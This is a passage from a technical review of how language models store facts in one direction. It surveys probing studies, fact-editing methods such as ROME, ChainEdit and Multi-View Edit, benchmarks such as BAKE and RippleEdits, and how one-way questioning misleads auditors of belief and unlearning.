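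Maps whose answers are countries formed another such group. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as "country of", rather than specific relations. They found the same pattern in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B, using up to 79 relations.

A property of this kind has no argument order. A map that finds the country associated with a thing can work the same way for a capital city and a national dish, although "capital of" and "dish from" are different relations. So the map's success is not evidence that the model represents "capital of" as a directed relation between two places.

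In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) tested what each part of the formula does. They took 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city and calculated one formula for capitals and another for largest cities. The formula for capitals gave the right city for 12 countries, and the number was still 12 when they replaced its subject part, βWs, with the one from the formula for largest cities. The constant b alone gave the right city for none. So the matrix seems to supply what the model associates with a country, while the constant selects the kind of answer. Transposing the matrix to get the inverse relation, as in RESCAL, would make little sense here, because much of what is specific to the relation isn't in the matrix.

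Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, report results from GPT-J that fit this division of labour. Leaving the constant out of the formula lowered its match with the model only from 95 to 90 percent for word forms such as plurals, but from 61 to 40 percent for other relations.

### Why family relations are hard to decode

The maps work worst for the kind of fact that reversal tests often use. In OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues found that the maps matched the model's answers for 87.5 percent of countries and their capitals, but only 7.5 percent of people and their fathers.

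They could largely predict how well the formula would work for a relation without using the relation itself. They gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "France is known for", and estimated which words it was likely to produce next. The higher the correct answer ranked among those words, the better the formula tended to work for that relation, with a correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations. Countries are closely associated with their capitals, but few people are known for their parents. When the model wrote freely about a person, it mentioned the father in 11 percent of cases and the mother in 10 percent.

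The same study compared the formula's success with how often the two names appear together in OLMo's training documents. The formula worked better for relations in which documents about the subject usually mention the object (a correlation of 0.45) and worse for those in which documents about the object usually mention the subject (−0.41). These correlations may not reflect direction, because the counts don't include the order of the names. Relations with few possible answers would also produce this pattern. For example, most texts about a French landmark mention France, but few texts about France mention that landmark. The formula's success correlated more strongly (0.57) with how common the object was by itself.

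A trained probe can do better than a formula calculated from eight examples. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* trained a linear map for each relation, from the subject's hidden state to the vector the model uses to write the first token of the answer. They tested two Llama models and Qwen3-14B on T-REx facts the models knew. The maps ranked the right token first 53 to 55 percent of the time, compared with 14 to 18 percent for always giving the most common answer. Accuracy peaked about three quarters of the way through the layers.

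This is good evidence that a subject's state contains many of its attributes in a form that is easy to read out, as we would expect from Geva and colleagues' account of recall. But these maps also start from the subject, so finding Mary in the state for Tom would not show whether the state for Mary contains Tom. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence from pretrained models is only correlational.

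How well such maps work depends on the relation, and Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) found in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* that it also varies between models, between layers and with the wording of the question.

### Swapping two words

Testing order sensitivity requires a probe that takes both words as input, so that researchers can swap them. Cao and colleagues built such a probe from the bilinear score and applied it to six relations between nouns. Hypernymy, which leads from "robin" to the more general "bird", is the inverse of hyponymy. Holonymy, which leads from a part to the whole, as from "leg" to "body", is the inverse of meronymy. The other two relations, synonymy and antonymy, are symmetric.

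The nouns came from articles in which people had marked the sense of every word. The researchers took each noun's final-layer state from the sentence it appeared in and never paired two words from the same sentence, so the state for "robin" was computed without the paired "bird" in the input. They compared LLaMA-3.1-8B, the masked language model ModernBERT and the diffusion model LLaDA-8B with fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector.

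The probe has one matrix for each relation and one for unrelated pairs. It calculates a bilinear score with each matrix and outputs the category with the highest score. Such a probe could easily succeed for the wrong reasons, for example by memorising that "animal" is usually the more general word. This was a serious problem in earlier research on BERT. According to Cao and colleagues, a probe for hypernymy scored above 90 percent when one of the two words had appeared in its training data, but below 60 percent when both were new.

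They therefore split the data by dictionary word, so that a probe trained on "leg" was never tested on "leg" or "legs". They also kept only one order of each pair, so the probe never saw both "robin, bird" and "bird, robin" in training. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe on random vectors and subtracted its score from the original probe's.

Their directionality score for a relation r is the share of its pairs (w, v) for which

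the probe answers r for (w, v), and r⁻¹ for (v, w).

The probe has to label "robin" and "bird" as hypernymy in this order and as hyponymy when the words are swapped. It has to label synonyms as synonymy in both orders. The table shows the scores after subtracting the control, where 1 would be perfect.

| Relation | LLaMA-3.1-8B | ModernBERT | LLaDA-8B | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
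| Hyponymy | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Holonymy | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Meronymy | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Synonymy | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Antonymy | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The best score is only 0.18, for hypernymy in LLaMA, and LLaMA's average is 0.09. Before the control's score was subtracted, LLaMA scored 0.25 on hypernymy, so the control scored about 0.07. Guessing would give a similar score. Hypernymy and hyponymy each make up about 28 percent of the pairs, so a probe that guessed in these proportions would get both orders right about 8 percent of the time (0.28 × 0.28 ≈ 0.08).

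### Reasons for the low scores

The low directionality scores don't necessarily mean that the models confuse the two orders, because a pair counts only if the probe first recognises the relation, and it often didn't. Cao and colleagues measured recognition with F1, which combines the share of a relation's pairs that the probe finds with the share of its guesses that are right. After subtracting the control, LLaMA's F1 was between 0.10 and 0.27 for the six relations. A clearer measure of directionality would use only the pairs that the probe classified as either hypernymy or hyponymy, and count how often it chose the right one.

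The probe's design may also lower the scores. If its matrix for hyponymy were the transpose of its matrix for hypernymy, and the other matrices matched in the same way, swapping two words would automatically invert the answer. The training doesn't enforce this. With LLaMA's vectors of 4,096 numbers, each matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while the data contain only 3,571 distinct pairs of word senses for hypernymy. The probe may have had too little data to learn matching matrices. Forcing them to match would make the directionality score meaningless, since every recognised pair would pass. But the probe's accuracy on hypernymy and hyponymy would then measure direction better, because only the antisymmetric part of the matrix could distinguish the two relations.

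Using the final layer probably hurts as well. Hernandez and colleagues found that in GPT-J, some relations were easy to decode in the middle layers but not in later ones, perhaps because the later layers are used mainly to predict the next word. The bilinear structure that Kim and colleagues found in their small models was also strongest in the middle layers.

On the other hand, the scores for hypernymy could overstate how much the models know about relations between words. Cao and colleagues measured how much of LLaMA's directionality score depends on the noun itself and how much on its context. To remove the noun, they used the hidden state of the word before it. To remove the context, they changed the attention so that each token attended only to itself, or equally to every token. Removing the noun lowered the score for hypernymy by an average of 0.17, compared with 0.02 for removing the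 context. The result for hyponymy was almost the same. In ModernBERT and LLaDA, the context mattered slightly more than the noun for these two relations. (One passage in the paper has this the wrong way round, but its tables, abstract and conclusion agree.)

LLaMA's score therefore comes almost entirely from the words themselves. If the state for "bird" marks it as a fairly general term and the state for "robin" marks it as a specific one, a probe could get the direction right without the model having stored any link between them. DistMult benefits similarly on Freebase, where many relations connect different types of things. Tom and Mary are both people, so a probe would have no such clue about which of them is the parent.

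### Both words in one prompt

Order sensitivity looks much stronger when both words are in the same prompt. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) put pairs of words into short prompts such as "The word dog relates to animal". They averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in a layer and trained a linear probe to classify the relation. Then they reversed the words in the test prompts and expected the probe's answer to change from hypernymy to hyponymy, or vice versa. No dictionary word appeared in both the training and the test pairs.

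| Pairs | Model | Original order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 81% |
| Hypernymy | GPT-2 | 71% | 63% |
| Hyponymy | Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 65% |
| Hyponymy | GPT-2 | 74% | 45% |
| Unrelated | Llama 3.1 8B | 91% | 91% |

A probe that ignored word order would give the same answer for both versions and get very few of the reversed pairs right. Llama's scores of 81 and 65 percent show that its states reflect the order. Averaging the states would erase this information if each state depended only on its own word. The information remains after averaging because a token's state also depends on its position and on the tokens before it.

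Diera and Scherp emphasise that reversal hurts hyponymy more than hypernymy, and conclude that models represent the two directions unequally. But they use "hypernymy" for "dog, animal" in one example and for "animal, dog" in another, so the scores don't clearly show which direction is easier.

The results can still be compared with those of Cao and colleagues, who tested the same Llama model. If 88 percent of a group of pairs are right in one order and at least 65 percent in the other, at least 88 + 65 − 100 = 53 percent are right in both. The equivalent figure in Cao and colleagues' test, without subtracting the control, is 25 percent. The tests differ in several ways, including the layer and the number of relations the probe had to choose from. The gap is probably partly because a model that processes "dog" and "animal" together can compare them, and a probe can read the result from its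 states, whereas the probe has to make the comparison itself when the words are in separate sentences.

Diera and Scherp also looked for the parts of the hidden state that carry each relation. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a set of 32,768. For each relation in Llama, they selected the 256 features with the most weight in a probe. Adding these features to the states for unrelated words made the probe predict hypernymy 69 percentage points more often and hyponymy 75 points more often. Removing them from real examples made the probe stop predicting the correct relation for 35 percent of the hypernymy pairs and 41 percent of the hyponymy pairs.

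Changing randomly chosen features had less than a tenth of the effect. Still, it isn't surprising that changing the features a probe relies on most also changes its answer. The researchers measured only the probe's answers, not the model's next words, and they don't claim that Llama itself uses these features to tell the two relations apart.

### Choosing between a relation and its inverse

The most direct test of whether models get the direction right examines their answers, not their activations. In *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, Efeoglu and Paschke (2026) gave five open models a sentence about two entities and asked for the relation from one to the other. One example uses a sentence about Niels Bohr and his son Aage. The options for the relation from Aage to Niels Bohr are "child", "father" and "followed by", and a second question covers the relation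 from Niels Bohr to Aage. The models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the 5,457 sentences came from two existing datasets, FewRel and TekGen.

On FewRel, the average score was 35 percent in one direction and 54 percent in the other. Replacing the names with "XXX" and "YYY" narrowed this gap from 19 to 11 points, so the names may explain part of it. On TekGen, the scores for the two directions differed by an average of 43 points for a given model and pair of inverse relations. But which direction scored higher varied, so the differences cancelled out and the overall averages were almost equal, at 56 and 55 percent.

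However, the wording of the question is a problem. The expected answer for Aage and Niels Bohr is "child", because Aage is Niels Bohr's child. In the usual notation for triples, (Aage, child, Niels Bohr) would mean the opposite, that Aage's child is Niels Bohr. Some of the prompts defined the relation this way ("subject has object as biological, foster, and/or adoptive child"), so a model that followed the definition would get the answer wrong.

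Some of the scores are so far below what guessing among three options would give that poor understanding can't be the only reason. Without definitions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 1 and 3 percent on FewRel in the two directions, and Mistral-7B scored 2 percent in both. These models may have consistently read the question the other way round, or given answers in a form that the scoring didn't accept. The results show that small models can be unreliable when they have to name the direction of a relation, but Efeoglu and Paschke's test can't distinguish a model that confuses who is whose child from one that misunderstands the question.

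### Testing named people

None of these studies tests whether a pretrained model's hidden states for two people record which one is the parent. Researchers could test this by fitting a matrix M for "parent of" to the hidden states of real parents and children, much as Kim and colleagues did for invented families. They could then compare the scores for the two orders, sᵀ M o and oᵀ M s, on families not used to fit M.

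The test would have to control for fame. When a celebrity is the child, the parent is usually less famous, so a probe could learn to pick the less famous person as the parent. The test would therefore need as many families with a famous parent as with a famous child. There is good evidence that pretrained models register the order of words in a prompt, and weaker evidence that their internal states for separate nouns indicate which noun is more general. It is not yet known whether they are also sensitive to order in stored facts about people.

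## What this means for editing facts

Model editing lets developers correct a wrong fact with a small, targeted change to a model's weights, without retraining the model. Most editing methods change only one direction of a fact. For example, after developers correct the name of Tom's mother, the model may give the right name but still say that Tom is the son of the woman it named before.

### How a rank-one edit works

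ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) is the method that Meng and colleagues developed from their causal tracing experiments. It treats one matrix W in an MLP block as a memory that turns keys into values. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, describe the principle behind ROME and its successors. The key k encodes the entity, the value v encodes the relation and the answer, and the editor looks for a change Δ such that

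(W + Δ) k = v*,

where v* is a value that makes the model give the new answer. The editor reads the key at the last token of the entity's name. It finds v* by gradient descent, which adjusts the value until the model predicts the new answer. In ROME, a second term in the loss discourages changes to what the model predicts after "Tom is", so that it doesn't forget what else it knows about him.

ROME then updates the matrix in a single step:

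new W = W + (v* − W k) (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀ k).

The first bracket is the difference between the value the editor wants and the value the matrix gives now. C holds statistics about the keys that ordinary text produces, and it reduces the change along directions that many keys share. Multiplying the new W by k gives W k + (v* − W k) = v*, as intended. The added matrix is one column times one row, so it has rank one.

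A memory with three people in it shows what this does to the reverse fact. Let Tom be (1, 0, 0), Mary (0, 1, 0) and Ruth (0, 0, 1), and suppose the model has learned both directions as separate entries:

W = Mary Tomᵀ + Tom Maryᵀ.

Now an editor changes Tom's mother from Mary to Ruth. If C is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is, ROME adds (Ruth − Mary) Tomᵀ, and the result is

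new W = Ruth Tomᵀ + Tom Maryᵀ.

Looking up each person gives

new W Tom = Ruth

new W Mary = Tom

new W Ruth = 0.

After the edit, the model outputs Ruth as Tom's mother but still outputs Tom as Mary's son, and it has no answer for Ruth's son. The edit replaced the entry under Tom but did not change the entry under Mary.

Real keys overlap a little, so an edit also changes the output for other keys. For any key q, the output changes by (v* − W k) multiplied by

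α = (C⁻¹k)ᵀ q / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀ k).

Guo and colleagues call this number the trigger strength and measured it for 1,000 edits to the diffusion model LLaDA. With only a forward key in place, rewordings of the forward question had a trigger strength of about 0.61, compared with 0.08 for reverse questions. Even a strength of 1 wouldn't produce the right reverse answer, because the change pushes the output towards "Ruth" and the correct answer to the question about Ruth's son is "Tom".

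Protecting other facts better may make this worse. Park and colleagues remove from the key the features that many entities share, such as being a proper noun, so that an edit about one entity disturbs the others less. A key that contains only what is specific to Tom should be even less likely to match a question about Ruth.

### What editing a marriage should change

Suppose Mary's husband is Bob, Tom is their son, and an editor changes Mary's husband to Carl. Which other facts should change depends on why her husband changed.

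| Question | Before the edit | If "Bob" was a mistake | If Mary has remarried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Mary's husband? | Bob | Carl | Carl |
| Who is Carl's wife? | Nobody | Mary | Mary |
| Is Mary Bob's wife? | Yes | No | No, his former wife |
| Who is Tom's father? | Bob | Possibly Carl | Bob |
| Is Tom Carl's son? | No | Possibly | No, his stepson |
| Who is Mary's son? | Tom | Tom | Tom |

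In both cases, it follows that the new reverse fact is true and the old one isn't, at least where people have one spouse at a time. If Carl already had a wife, her entry has to change too. But the facts about Tom don't follow from the sentence "Mary's husband is Carl", which is the same in both columns.

Philosophers and logicians study this problem as belief revision, or how to change a set of beliefs after learning something that contradicts it. There are usually several ways to make the beliefs consistent again. *Fundamental Problems with Model Editing*, a 2024 paper by Hase and colleagues, treats editing as a case of belief revision. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, the paper argues that no simple solution exists, that getting the logical consequences right is still a core requirement, and that current methods often fail to produce coherent beliefs.

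Sometimes it is unclear whose facts an edit should change. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an edit that makes two people siblings. If siblings share a father, the father recorded for one of them must change, but it could be either one. The paper's system can list both options and let the user choose.

Relations that link many subjects to one object cause another difficulty. If an editor changes Tom's birthplace from Leeds to York, Tom becomes one of thousands of correct answers to "Who was born in York?", so the model doesn't have to pick him.

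Anyone who also edits the reverse fact has to know whether the relation allows several answers, and what the other answers are. Suppose Ruth already has a son, Ben, so that W Ruth = Ben. Setting the value for Ruth to "Tom" replaces Ben, when the right value would represent both sons. Similarly, if Mary has a daughter, Eve, removing Tom from Mary's entry should leave Eve there.

### Testing edits in reverse

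By 2022, researchers had noticed that ROME's edits fail in reverse. *Untying the Reversal Curse via Bidirectional Language Model Editing* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark called BAKE to measure this failure. It contains false edits, such as changing "Paris is the capital of France" to "Paris is the capital of England". The reverse question is "What is the capital of England?", which the edited model should answer with "Paris". Where a reverse question could have several answers, BAKE asks only for a yes or no. After ROME edits, Llama-2 7B gave the new answer to 99.7 percent of the forward questions but only 0.26 percent of the open reverse questions.

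A later version of the paper adds newer models and editing methods. The table shows results for four of the nine methods on Llama-3 8B, in percent.

| Method | Forward question | Open reverse question | Yes/no reverse question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.7 | 0.2 | 34.9 |
| AlphaEdit, which protects existing knowledge | 98.5 | 0.9 | 30.2 |
| WISE, which stores edits outside the original weights | 98.6 | 4.1 | 41.2 |
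| IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt | 98.0 | 51.8 | 76.8 |

Stricter scoring of the open reverse questions can't explain the gap between forward and reverse results. A forward answer counts as correct if the new object becomes more probable than the old one, while a reverse answer has to be the model's top choice. But for most methods, the probability of the correct reverse answer stayed the same or fell after the edit, and the old answer remained far more probable. The edits seem to have left no hidden reverse link that the model failed to recall.

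Some of the reverse failures are also reasonable. The edit gives Paris a new country but leaves "London is the capital of England" in place, so a model that answers "London" is repeating a fact it still stores. A complete edit would have to remove London's entry as well. BAKE's reverse questions start from the new object, England, so they don't test whether the model still answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France.

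The yes/no scores are a poor measure of reverse access. "Is Paris the capital of England?" mentions Paris, so a model can look up the edited entry and answer yes. Guo and colleagues also found that, without any edit, LLaDA answered yes to 31 percent of BAKE's yes/no questions and Dream to 18 percent. They point out that BAKE assumed a starting score of zero for autoregressive models instead of measuring it.

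IKE does far better because it puts the new fact in the prompt. It still answers only about half of the open reverse questions, whereas GPT-3 answered nearly all such questions when Berglund and colleagues put facts about invented people in the prompt. In a sample of 1,000 edits, most of IKE's errors repeated the old answer, so the conflict with what the model had already learned probably explains much of the difference.

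The 2023 version of the paper also proposed a remedy called BIRD. While computing an edit, BIRD pushes the representation of the subject plus the relation towards the new object, and that of the new object plus the inverse relation towards the subject. TransE has the same goals. On open reverse questions, BIRD barely improved on ROME, raising the score from 0.26 to 0.28 percent on Llama-2 and from 2.8 to 2.9 percent on GPT-J.

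### Writing both directions

The obvious alternative is to edit the reverse fact too. Multi-View Edit, which Guo and colleagues published in October 2026, does this for diffusion models. The method needs only one sentence, because a diffusion model can fill in a blank anywhere in it.

To store "Tom's mother is Ruth", the method makes forward copies of the sentence with "Ruth" hidden and reverse copies with "Tom" hidden. Some copies also hide part of the relation, so that the edit depends less on the exact wording. The method then finds one value that makes the model fill in "Ruth" in all the forward copies, and another that makes it fill in "Tom" in all the reverse copies. It averages the keys for each direction and writes both key-value pairs into the same early part of the model with an update like ROME's.

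The table shows how often the edited models preferred the new answer to BAKE's open reverse questions.

| What the edit writes | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.4% | 20.3% |
| Forward fact only | 22.5% | 20.1% |
| Both directions, relation fully visible | 42.0% | 73.0% |
| Both directions, relation partly hidden in some copies | 63.2% | 83.6% |

Reverse answers improved only when the editor wrote the reverse fact explicitly. The trigger strength for reverse questions also rose, from 0.08 with a forward key alone to 0.56 with a reverse key added and 0.61 with the full method. Such an edit stores two entries in the same weights, each with its own key and value, so a later edit could change one without changing the other.

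Published editors for autoregressive models gained less than three points on BAKE's open reverse questions. Those results come from different models and different sets of edits, so they give only a rough idea of the advantage. Editors such as ROME also wrote only the forward fact, so the comparison isn't between two ways of writing the reverse one. Someone could run ROME a second time on "Ruth's son is Tom", but they would need to know the inverse relation and Tom's sex. Hiding "Tom" in the original sentence doesn't require knowing either.

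The scores can overstate how well the edits worked, because an answer counts as correct if the model assigns it a higher probability than the old one, even though the model might still say something else. In a separate test, Guo and colleagues had the edited models write free answers to forward questions that the models had previously got wrong. Even when the question matched the edit, LLaDA got only 17.6 percent fully right and Dream 23.8 percent.

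The method also requires knowing which words are the subject, the relation and the object. None of its copies mentions Mary, so it has no step that removes Tom from her entry.

### Deriving the other facts with rules

ChainEdit, built by Dong and colleagues, extends the same idea to other facts that an edit should change. It works out these consequences before making the edit.

The system first collects patterns from Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph. For each relation, it looks for inverse relations and for paths of two or three steps that often connect the same two things. This produces 3,120 candidate rules, such as "a person's mother is the spouse of that person's father". The system then uses the language model to classify each rule as generally true or not, and keeps about 180.

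Suppose an editor now changes Tom's father to Carl. The rule about mothers applies, so the system queries the language model for Carl's spouse. If the answer is Ruth, the system adds "Tom's mother is Ruth" to the list and makes both edits together.

Dong and colleagues tested this on RippleEdits, a 2024 benchmark by Cohen and colleagues that measures how edits affect related facts. Its logical generalization score covers facts that follow from the edited relation, such as a new sibling's parents. Other scores cover two-step questions, other names for the subject, and facts that should stay the same.

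*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher scores for ordinary editing methods on the same benchmark, but its experiments also gave every method the related facts to edit. The paper's own method, JNO, plans all these edits jointly and refuses those that look likely to fail.

| Editing method | Facts the editor receives | Logical generalization |
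|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary methods (Dong and colleagues) | The edited fact | 16.5–23.7% |
| The same methods with ChainEdit | The edited fact and those the rules imply | 55.6–65.7% |
| Nine other methods (Huang and colleagues) | The edited fact and related facts | 51.4–63.1% |
| JNO (Huang and colleagues) | The edited fact and related facts | 65.6–72.1% |

Both studies tested MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can make many edits at once. On Llama-3 8B, it scored 18.6 percent in the study that supplied only the edited fact and 58.3 percent in the study that also supplied the related facts. The setups differ in other ways, but most of the improvement probably comes from supplying the related facts. The high scores are therefore not evidence that edits spread to related facts by themselves.

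Missing knowledge doesn't explain the low scores either. Dong and colleagues also used only questions whose intermediate facts the model already knew. With an improved version of MEMIT, Llama-3 still scored 19.5 percent, compared with 71.0 percent when ChainEdit supplied the consequences. Even with the intermediate facts in the prompt, the score without ChainEdit reached only 33.1 percent.

Every extra edit risks damaging something. With ordinary MEMIT on Llama-3, ChainEdit lowered the success rate of the original edit from 99.8 to 90.0 percent, because MEMIT handles several edits about the same subject poorly. With the improved version of MEMIT, the rate was 98.2 percent. Dong and colleagues warn that adding rules may make the number of edits grow exponentially.

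ChainEdit's rules can be wrong in a particular case. A father's spouse may be a stepmother, and ChainEdit would then write a false fact into the model. It also takes the intermediate facts from the model, so if the model is wrong about Carl's wife, the edit would make it wrong about Tom's mother too.

Edits can also make a model wrong about facts that should stay the same. Huang and colleagues tested five methods on GPT-J and found that, on average, the model got about 65 percent of these facts right before the edit and wrong afterwards. JNO reduces this damage but succeeds on about 96 percent of the requested edits, compared with 99 percent for the best of the other methods.

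ChainEdit and JNO both write the implied facts as additional entries. This makes the answers agree right after the edit, but nothing keeps them in agreement later. If someone changes the entry for Tom's mother again, they have to find and change the same set of facts, including any that a rule added.

### Training an editor to spread its changes

In *PropMEND*, Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) tried to get related answers to change without editing each fact separately. An ordinary training step on a new sentence produces a gradient, which specifies how to adjust each weight. PropMEND trains a second network to alter this gradient so that the edited model can answer questions that depend on the new fact. For example, after an edit that makes Keir Starmer prime minister, the model should be able to say which party the prime minister belongs to.

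Liu and colleagues found that the edited sentence contained the exact answer to 32 percent of the questions about consequences in their RippleEdits test set. A model can get these right by repeating part of the edit. On the remaining questions, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 9.2 percent before editing, 12.7 percent after editing with MEMIT and 22.4 percent after editing with PropMEND. Putting the new fact in the prompt also gave 22.4 percent. Many of the questions concern obscure people, so the model may have lacked the other facts it needed.

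A second test used well-known places and other entities. The editor PropMEND scored 64.0 percent on the kinds of entities and relations it had seen in training, but only 17.7 percent in the hardest case, where both were new. It seems to have learned to work out the consequences of particular kinds of facts more than a general method for doing so.

Neither result is good evidence about reversal. The answer to a new reverse question is always the subject of the edited sentence, so these questions fall outside the 22.4 percent. The second test uses questions such as "What is the currency of the country that Adam Jacobson was born in?", which start from the subject and follow two relations forward. PropMEND makes a single update, but we can't tell from the scores whether that update changes one shared fact or several separate answers.

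### Training a model whose facts change together

Of the edits covered here, only those by Kim and colleagues changed a reverse answer without anyone writing that answer into the model or training specifically for it. They edited small models that they had trained on invented families. Only some of these models could reverse facts. In each model, they made 50 edits, one at a time, that gave a woman a new husband with the same surname. Each edit finetuned the output matrix of a single MLP block, and they repeated the experiment for each of the 12 layers.

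They then asked for the new husband's wife and children and for the children's father. Both kinds of model learned the new husband almost perfectly. The related answers usually changed too in the models that could reverse facts, but hardly changed in the others. The models that could reverse facts also preserved unrelated facts better.

This propagation worked better in models where a bilinear probe could read the relations more accurately from the hidden states. Probe accuracy accounted for about 94 percent of the variation in propagation (R² = 0.939). This is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because Kim and colleagues used the best layer for each measurement. Most of the models also probably fall into two groups, those that learned to reverse facts and those that didn't. Two groups far apart give a high R² even if probe accuracy is unrelated to propagation within each group.

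Edits spread best when the researchers made them in layers 1 to 4, although the bilinear structure was clearest in layers 6 to 9. They suggest that an edit has to be made in layers where the model is still forming its representation of a person, so that later layers can use the corrected version. Liu and colleagues similarly found that edits spread better from lower layers than from the top three, which were the layers edited by the method they started from.

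This is the closest anyone has come to editing a single relation that a model can use in both directions. But the shared surname again narrows the choice to three women, so a model could find the new husband's wife using only forward lookups. The test also always counts a change in the children's father as a success, because in these families a mother's husband is always the father. If the mother had remarried, that change would be an error.

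Kim and colleagues' score didn't include whether an edited model still gives the old fact in reverse, such as naming Mary as Bob's wife after an edit gives her a new husband. If the model stores a marriage as one fact, it should stop naming her immediately, but if it stores a separate fact for each direction, it should continue. Asking the edited models about the former husbands would be a simple way to tell which.

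Editing may also damage a suitable structure. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Nishi and colleagues, *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, which found, using artificial data, that editing can break up the way a model arranges related entities. This damage occurred alongside failures in reasoning. Kim and colleagues conclude that editors should check whether a model has the right structure before changing it, and use methods that preserve that structure. Nobody yet has a test that can check the structure for an individual fact in a large pretrained model, so an editor has to ask the model about the new spouse, the old spouse and the children separately.

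## What this means for checking what a model believes

An auditor who asks a model who Tom's mother is and gets the answer "Mary" has learned how the model answers one question. The same model may be unable to name Mary's son. So auditors need to define what counts as believing that Mary is Tom's mother before they can test whether the model believes it.

### Two readings of "believes"

Questions can ask for the same fact in both directions and in different wordings. On a strict reading, a model believes the fact only if it answers all of these questions correctly, while on a lenient reading, one correct answer is enough. Calderon and colleagues use a version of each, calling the strict one "knows" and the lenient one "encodes".

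The strict reading fits cases where people have to rely on the model. A program that checks family records will start from the mother about as often as from the child, so a model that can answer in only one direction is not much use. But the standard gets harder to meet with every question the auditor adds. A model with an independent 95 percent chance of answering each question correctly would pass a four-question test 81 percent of the time and a twenty-question test 36 percent of the time.

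The lenient reading suits checking whether a model still reveals a secret. A company that promised to remove someone's address from a model has broken that promise if even one question brings the address out. But this reading also counts lucky guesses as beliefs, and it allows a model to have contradictory beliefs. After an edit, a model may name Ruth as Tom's mother and still name Tom as Mary's son. On the lenient reading, it then believes that each woman is his mother, while on the strict reading it holds neither belief.

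One correct answer establishes belief only in the lenient sense, and one wrong answer rules it out only in the strict sense. Auditors usually want to certify either that a model reliably knows a fact or that it no longer has it. Both claims cover every question in Q, so a single answer can refute them but can't establish them.

### Facts that a one-way test misses

In the WikiProfile test, GPT-5 answered the reverse questions correctly without reasoning for 74 percent of the facts it had encoded. An auditor who asked only those questions would therefore wrongly report about 260 of every 1,000 encoded facts as absent. An auditor who asked only forward questions would wrongly report about 170.

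The published percentages also allow a rough estimate of how far these failures overlap. GPT-5 had encoded 95 percent of all the facts, and 34 percent of all the facts were encoded but failed at least one open question. That is 34/95, or about 358 of every 1,000 encoded facts. The number that failed in both directions is then 170 + 260 − 358 = 72. Rounded to the nearest ten, the 1,000 facts divide like this:

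| | Passes in reverse | Fails in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Passes forward | 640 | 190 |
| Fails forward | 100 | 70 |

On the strict reading, the reverse-only test would instead approve too many facts. Of the 740 it would approve, about 100 fail when the auditor asks forwards. An auditor who asked both ways and accepted a pass in either direction would miss only about 70 stored facts.

Reasoning reduces the 260 missed facts to about 70, though possibly with the help of forward lookups.

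Someone who checks a model by asking it questions is more likely to miss a stored fact if the fact is obscure. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5 percent of the obscure facts and 99.5 percent of the popular ones. It passed all four open questions for 63.3 percent of the obscure facts it had encoded and 84.6 percent of the popular ones. Private individuals are obscure by this measure, so a failed question about one of them is especially weak evidence that the model has stored nothing.

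### Facts that survive removal

The opposite error is to declare a fact removed when it has been removed in only one direction. The clearest evidence comes from unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model.

In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) built a benchmark from Wikidata facts, trained models to forget those facts using only direct questions, and then tested them with both direct and inverse questions. Their forgetting score is 1 minus the share of the correct answer's words that the model still produces in the right order, so a score of 1 means the model produces none of those words. The table shows scores before and after unlearning.

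| Model and method | Direct questions | Inverse questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, gradient ascent | 0.253 → 0.985 | 0.364 → 0.322 |
| Mistral-7B, NPO | 0.253 → 0.992 | 0.364 → 0.730 |
| Mistral-7B, NEDS | 0.253 → 1.000 | 0.364 → 0.562 |
| Llama-3-8B, NPO | 0.074 → 0.635 | 0.096 → 0.209 |
| Llama-3-8B, NEDS | 0.074 → 1.000 | 0.096 → 0.725 |
| Llama-3-8B, WISE | 0.074 → 0.324 | 0.096 → 0.445 |

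Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards, which makes the correct answer less probable. On Mistral, it removed almost all the knowledge that direct questions could detect, yet the model answered the inverse questions slightly better than before. An auditor who asked only the direct questions would have concluded that the removal worked. NPO penalises the correct answer more gently, and NEDS, which Dahal and colleagues propose, adds training that protects neighbouring facts. Both had some effect on inverse questions, but less than on direct ones.

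This is roughly what we would expect if the two directions have separate entries. Training on "Who is Tom's mother?" makes "Mary" a less likely answer without making "Tom" less likely. But in the last row, WISE, an editing method from the previous section, affected inverse questions more than direct ones, so an auditor can't simply pick the harder direction and test that.

The scores are averages over different sets of questions, 180 direct and 110 inverse, not the same facts asked both ways. They show that forgetting in one direction often fails to carry over to the other, but not how many individual facts survived in only one direction.

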